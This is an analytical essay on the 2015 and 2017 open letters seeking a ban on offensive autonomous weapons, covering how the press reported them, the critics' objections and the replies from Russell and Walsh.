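Russell also came to dislike the name. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his 2022 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, opens by describing the weapons as "commonly but misleadingly known as 'killer robots'". He evidently still expected readers to mistake his aim, because his first caveat was that he was not talking about banning all military uses of AI. He wrote that some uses, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial.

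### The 2017 letter to the United Nations

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, Musk among them, published the later letter to the UN that Walsh helped to organise. Unlike the researchers in 2015, they did not ask for a ban. They welcomed the decision of the CCW's member states to set up a group of governmental experts, offered technical advice, and urged the governments to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race in these weapons" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2017). They ended with a plea for governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", which the Future of Life Institute (2017) quoted in its article. Governments could do this through a ban, or through rules on where and how armed forces may use the weapons.

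The headlines were much firmer. *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017), a Fortune story, also widened the subject from autonomous weapons to robotic ones, which arguably include remotely piloted drones. The Guardian's headline, preserved in James Madison University's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017), kept to autonomous weapons. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that the founders were urging the UN to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but it also printed the whole letter, which did not urge a ban.

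Although the headline on Morris's story referred to a total ban, he wrote that the founders were calling for "strict oversight". He also noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the accompanying press release, which said the group wanted "a ban on their use internationally". The World Economic Forum republished his story as *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017). The new headline dropped "total" and correctly specified autonomous weapons, but still described the request as a ban.

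This time the exaggeration began with the organisers. The Future of Life Institute published the press release under a headline in which the companies "urge United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons". UNSW's *Open Letter to UN* page has the same headline with "act on" in place of "ban", which is accurate. The page gives the number of founders as 137, compared with 116 in the press release, so it is probably the later version, and the new wording may be a correction. The press release also uses the word "outright", but to describe what 19 governments had called for, not what the founders wanted.

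Reporters who announced a ban in 2017 had a better excuse than those who wrote "military AI" in 2015, because the 2017 letter's publicists had told them that the signatories wanted a ban. The Future of Life Institute also put "Call for Ban on Killer Robots" in the headline of its article about the 2017 letter. In that article, it described the 2015 letter, which did ask for a ban, as one that "called on countries to avoid engaging in an AI arms race".

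## Critics who argued against a wider ban, and the authors' replies

Several critics, like the headline writers, left out the limits of the proposed ban. They argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in general, and the organisers replied that nobody had proposed one. But only some of the critics' objections depended on this misreading, and a few critics had read the letter closely.

### Galliott and the ship-defence gun

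Two days after the announcement, Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015). He pointed out that the Australian Navy had for years used guns that fire thousands of rounds a minute as a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, such a gun finds, assesses and destroys its target by itself, so Galliott thought it met the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon. He wrote that nobody objects to these guns because they work far out at sea against fast, hostile objects and are very unlikely to kill a civilian.

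Walsh replied on 14 August. He named the gun as the Phalanx and said the example "completely misses the point", because the signatories wanted to ban only offensive weapons. Galliott had quoted the letter's opening definition, which makes no exception for defence, while Walsh relied on its closing request, which does. The Phalanx therefore fits the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon but falls outside the ban the signatories requested.

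Walsh added that it did not matter whether the weapons already existed. Anti-personnel mines existed before the treaty against them, and states have since destroyed 46 million. China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before those were banned. This is the better answer because it would hold even if Galliott had named an offensive weapon, and it does not rely on a word the signatories left undefined.

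Galliott also argued that no robot kills without human intervention, because engineers build it and a commander decides to use it. This objection depends on the letter's short definition, which lacks the Pentagon's words "once activated", rather than on a wider reading of the ban. Walsh called the claim false and cited the SGR-A1 sentry gun, which in automatic mode kills people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly raise their hands. The example shows what the signatories meant by "without human intervention", but it doesn't refute Galliott's literal point, because people built the gun and switched it on. The example is also awkward because Walsh's exemption for defensive weapons would mean a border gun wasn't banned.

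Galliott suspected that many signatories were really afraid of sentient robots, which he believed nobody would ever build. Walsh replied that the letter does not discuss sentience and that he was worried about swarms of armed quadcopters. Walsh was right about the text, though Galliott may have had a point about some of the signatories. In Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, a writer who had signed the letter said he wanted to avoid a contest between AI systems more intelligent than humans. The letter does not mention this concern, which is also different from a fear of sentience.

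Galliott's claim that UN bans are "virtually useless" applies fully to the letter as written. He pointed to people who had lost legs to recently laid mines. Walsh replied that several of the letter's precedents had worked, and that stigma had limited the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions even where some states broke the rules or stayed out. His examples show that an imperfect ban can be worth having, but they are weaker evidence that a ban would work on armed quadcopters, which are easier to make than most of those weapons and probably more useful.

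Walsh said Galliott wanted to welcome "offensive autonomous weapons", but Galliott never used the word "offensive" and asked for better regulation of "highly automated systems". Walsh also counted Japan's ambassador and, "for the time being", the US Department of Defense among supporters of a ban, but neither government had backed one at the CCW meeting that April.

### Wallace and the "imaginary proposals"

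On 5 August Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, criticised the proposed ban as "unrealistic and dangerous". He said protection was needed against rockets, drones and hacking. The letter's word "offensive" already exempts weapons that shoot down incoming rockets and drones, and software that keeps out hackers is not a weapon in the letter's sense. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied jointly that Wallace was attacking "imaginary proposals". Tegmark (2015) announced their reply in *Wallace defends AI weapons*.

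They were right about his examples, but they also wrote of limiting AI's "military use", which literally includes mine clearing and translation. Tegmark's headline is also imprecise. Wallace did defend AI weapons, since an anti-rocket system that uses AI is one, but a reader of the headline would naturally assume that his opponents were against all of them. Wallace's claim that a ban is unrealistic does not depend on the ban's scope, since a government might ignore a narrow ban as easily as a wide one.

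### Welsh and Simpson on the word "offensive"

Sean Welsh (2015), in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, an article for The Conversation, observed that defensive autonomous weapons were "apparently, acceptable" under the letter's proposed ban. He guessed that the reason was political, since NATO, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf Emirates had spent billions on defensive systems such as Patriot, Phalanx and C-RAM and would not support banning them.

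Welsh gave no evidence for this guess, and he attributed the calculation to "the campaign", although the researchers had written the letter. He also thought the exemption set the letter apart from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but the Campaign later said its ban would cover only offensive weapons, according to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*. Russell defended the exemption on the principle that anti-missile missiles kill nobody. The exemption could easily have been both principled and convenient. Russell's reason doesn't fully cover Patriot, though, which can also shoot down crewed aircraft.

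Welsh mainly objected that the letter told researchers to keep away from military AI so as not to "tarnish" their field. He replied that AI had military origins, in Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and that armies had since paid for valuable research in psychology. His objection depends on reading the letter as a call to ban military AI, but the signatories feared that AI weapons would tarnish the field, and neither codebreaking nor psychology is a weapon. Their loose language encouraged his reading, though. Welsh wrote that the "global AI arms race" had begun in the 1940s, using their phrase in its ordinary sense, which is much broader than a race to build autonomous weapons.

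Welsh had a better argument for not signing. He listed six worries that he said the letter left out, including whether a robot can tell a civilian from a soldier, whether it can judge if a target is worth the likely civilian deaths, and who is responsible for what it does. One of the six, that robots make war more likely, is in the letter. He thought AI researchers were the right people to work on these problems, and that governments should set policy after experiments had shown what machines can do. The ban would not necessarily stop such experiments, since the signatories asked to ban weapons and did not mention research.

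In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, Tom Simpson, a former Royal Marines commando who teaches philosophy at Oxford, kept the letter's word "offensive" but described its request as a ban on research and development. He could reasonably infer that the ban covered development, because the letter warns against "AI weapon development" and the Campaign wanted to ban development too, but he added research himself.

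Simpson also assumed that Western governments, universities and companies would be imposing the ban on themselves. He argued that war is bad for humanity, but that a country may still prepare for it until everyone has given it up. In his example, American planners in the late 1940s would have been right to develop a rifle like the M16 if they had foreseen the Kalashnikov. This is a good argument against disarming alone, but the signatories cited international agreements as precedents, and those bind rivals too. Simpson accepted that a ban could be justified if it also held for enemies. He thought this plausible for expensive weapons that few countries can build, but not for weapons that people can make in a basement. That objection still applies when the letter is read correctly, because cheap weapons were the signatories' main concern.

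Simpson preferred "domestic and international arms control regimes" to a ban. A treaty that bans a weapon is a form of arms control, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. He noted that the Kalashnikov became the weapon of small wars largely because the Soviet Union gave it to the insurgents it favoured, and that more of the rifles emerged after the Soviet collapse. Walsh also wanted to keep arms makers from selling autonomous weapons.

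Simpson's most serious objection was to the exemption itself. An army under attack by hundreds of small drones would need its own swarm to stop them, and whether the software looks for machines or people is "a matter of detail". Scharre had also doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, but Simpson argued that small drones make this especially hard because a government could legally build a large defensive swarm, then turn it against people by changing the software.

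One answer is to regulate the hardware instead, because inspectors can weigh a drone more easily than they can establish its purpose. Russell described a meeting at Tegmark's house in late 2019 where supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons considered a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would rule out small weapons for killing people but still permit autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ammunition under 400 grams. Russell thought the compromise far from ideal, because it would in practice accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

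### Ackerman's case for armed robots

Evan Ackerman, robotics editor of IEEE Spectrum, published his criticism the day after the announcement. He correctly quoted the request as a "ban on offensive autonomous weapons", but left out the words about human control. His position predated the headlines about the letter, since *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, his earlier article, had opposed a ban that Human Rights Watch proposed.

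Ackerman argued that governments could not prevent armed robots, because there is a commercial market for delivery drones with the endurance, autonomy and payload that military drones also need. He also argued that armed robots might kill fewer people by mistake. Rules of engagement require a soldier to consider whether a target has a weapon, has pointed it or has fired it, and Ackerman thought sensors could detect these things at least as well as a person could. He compared the robots to self-driving cars, which he said would be worth having if they were even 5 per cent safer than human drivers. He suggested that people might be obliged to develop armed robots if doing so could reduce casualties.

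The objection still applies when the word "offensive" is restored. If a robot attacking a town would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths in the cases it covers. The signatories had acknowledged only that robots could reduce casualties for the side that owns them.

Ackerman's critic at Gizmodo replied that Ackerman had ignored the phrase "beyond meaningful human control". If setting a robot's rules in advance counts as meaningful human control, Ackerman's robots might be legal and he would have no quarrel with the letter. If a person must control each attack, the ban covers his robots and his objection remains.

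Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* suggested a more useful reply, that software able to tell civilians from combatants could help human soldiers do so. Walsh made a similar point to a House of Lords committee in April 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*. A person could choose the target and fire, and the weapon would act on its own only to call off the attack if the target turned out not to be a legitimate military one. This would give much of the accuracy that Ackerman wanted without letting a machine choose whom to kill. It would not help where a person lacks the time or the radio link needed to choose a target.

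Russell questioned the assumption that armies would use autonomous weapons as they use piloted drones. If more parties used them, more often and in less clear-cut situations, civilian deaths could rise even if each weapon were more accurate than a soldier. Wallach (2015), in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics*, agreed that robots had real benefits, but argued that one accidental war would wipe out those benefits. These replies weaken Ackerman's argument but don't disprove it, because it depends on how often armies would use the weapons, which nobody knew in 2015. The Georgia Tech roboticist Ron Arkin was not against a ban in principle, but wanted research to continue because robots might reduce civilian casualties (*Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature*, Georgia Tech, 2015).

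Russell conceded part of Ackerman's point about whether a ban is possible. In UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he told the same Lords committee that it would be hard to stop the software from spreading. He wanted a ban on the physical weapons, to prevent mass production. He said Islamic State could convert small numbers of civilian drones, but could not have made millions of weapons in a factory unnoticed. He added that human pilots would be more effective when there were only a few drones.

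Ackerman's point about delivery drones is therefore a stronger argument against banning a technology, which the signatories had not requested, than against banning a weapon. Verification is a harder problem. The committee's chair asked how inspectors could tell whether a weapon was autonomous when the difference might be only lines of code. Russell proposed that piloted weapons have a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuits, so that new software alone could not make them autonomous.

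In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, nominated advocates of a ban on "killer robots" for its annual Luddite award (ITIF, 2015). Its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that replacing soldiers with robots would make armies more capable and put fewer of their people at risk, Gizmodo Australia reported. His argument also applies to the narrow ban. Russell replied in his 2023 evidence that robots keep soldiers out of harm's way only if the enemy has none.

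Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, restated the letter's full phrase and responded to the charge that a ban would harm AI research. They wrote that biology and chemistry had flourished after the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The comparison works for a ban on one class of weapon, but it would be much less reassuring if they had wanted to ban military AI, since armies pay for a good deal of research.

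### The British government's objection

Russell told the Lords committee that Michael Fallon, Britain's defence secretary in 2016, had replied to "a letter from the AI community asking the Government to consider a ban". By Russell's account, Fallon wrote that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist and that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define".

Russell did not identify that letter. It may have been the 2015 letter, but that has no addressee and contains no request to the British government, so a separate letter seems at least as likely. British ministers used similar words elsewhere. Earl Howe, answering for the Ministry of Defence on 13 December 2016, said such systems were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all". On 6 January 2017 the government told campaign groups that it was hard to regulate or prohibit "something we are unable to define", according to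 Article 36's *UK government*. The government was replying to the groups' own letter of 2 December, not to the researchers.

Galliott had used a broad definition of autonomous weapons. Britain's was unusually narrow, requiring a machine "capable of accepting higher-level intent". Russell explained that it classed most of what other countries call autonomous weapons as automated rather than autonomous. Britain could therefore renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any existing weapon. Russell said this also made a ban hard to draft, because if no weapon meets the definition, there is nothing for further qualifications to apply to.

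The complaint about definitions does apply to the letter, whose authors had left the details to diplomats. Walsh told the Lords committee that worrying about definitions was a distraction. No UN treaty on nuclear weapons defines a nuclear weapon, he said, and states would reach an informal understanding of autonomy in the same way. He expected this understanding to allow Brimstone, a British fire-and-forget missile, but not weapons that act by themselves for minutes, hours or days. Governments agreed on a written definition in the CCW's report of September 2026.

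Britain has also opposed a treaty for a reason closer to Ackerman's. In a reply quoted by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, the government said new technology could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law and better protect people who are not fighting. It called a binding treaty that hampered such technology "counterproductive".
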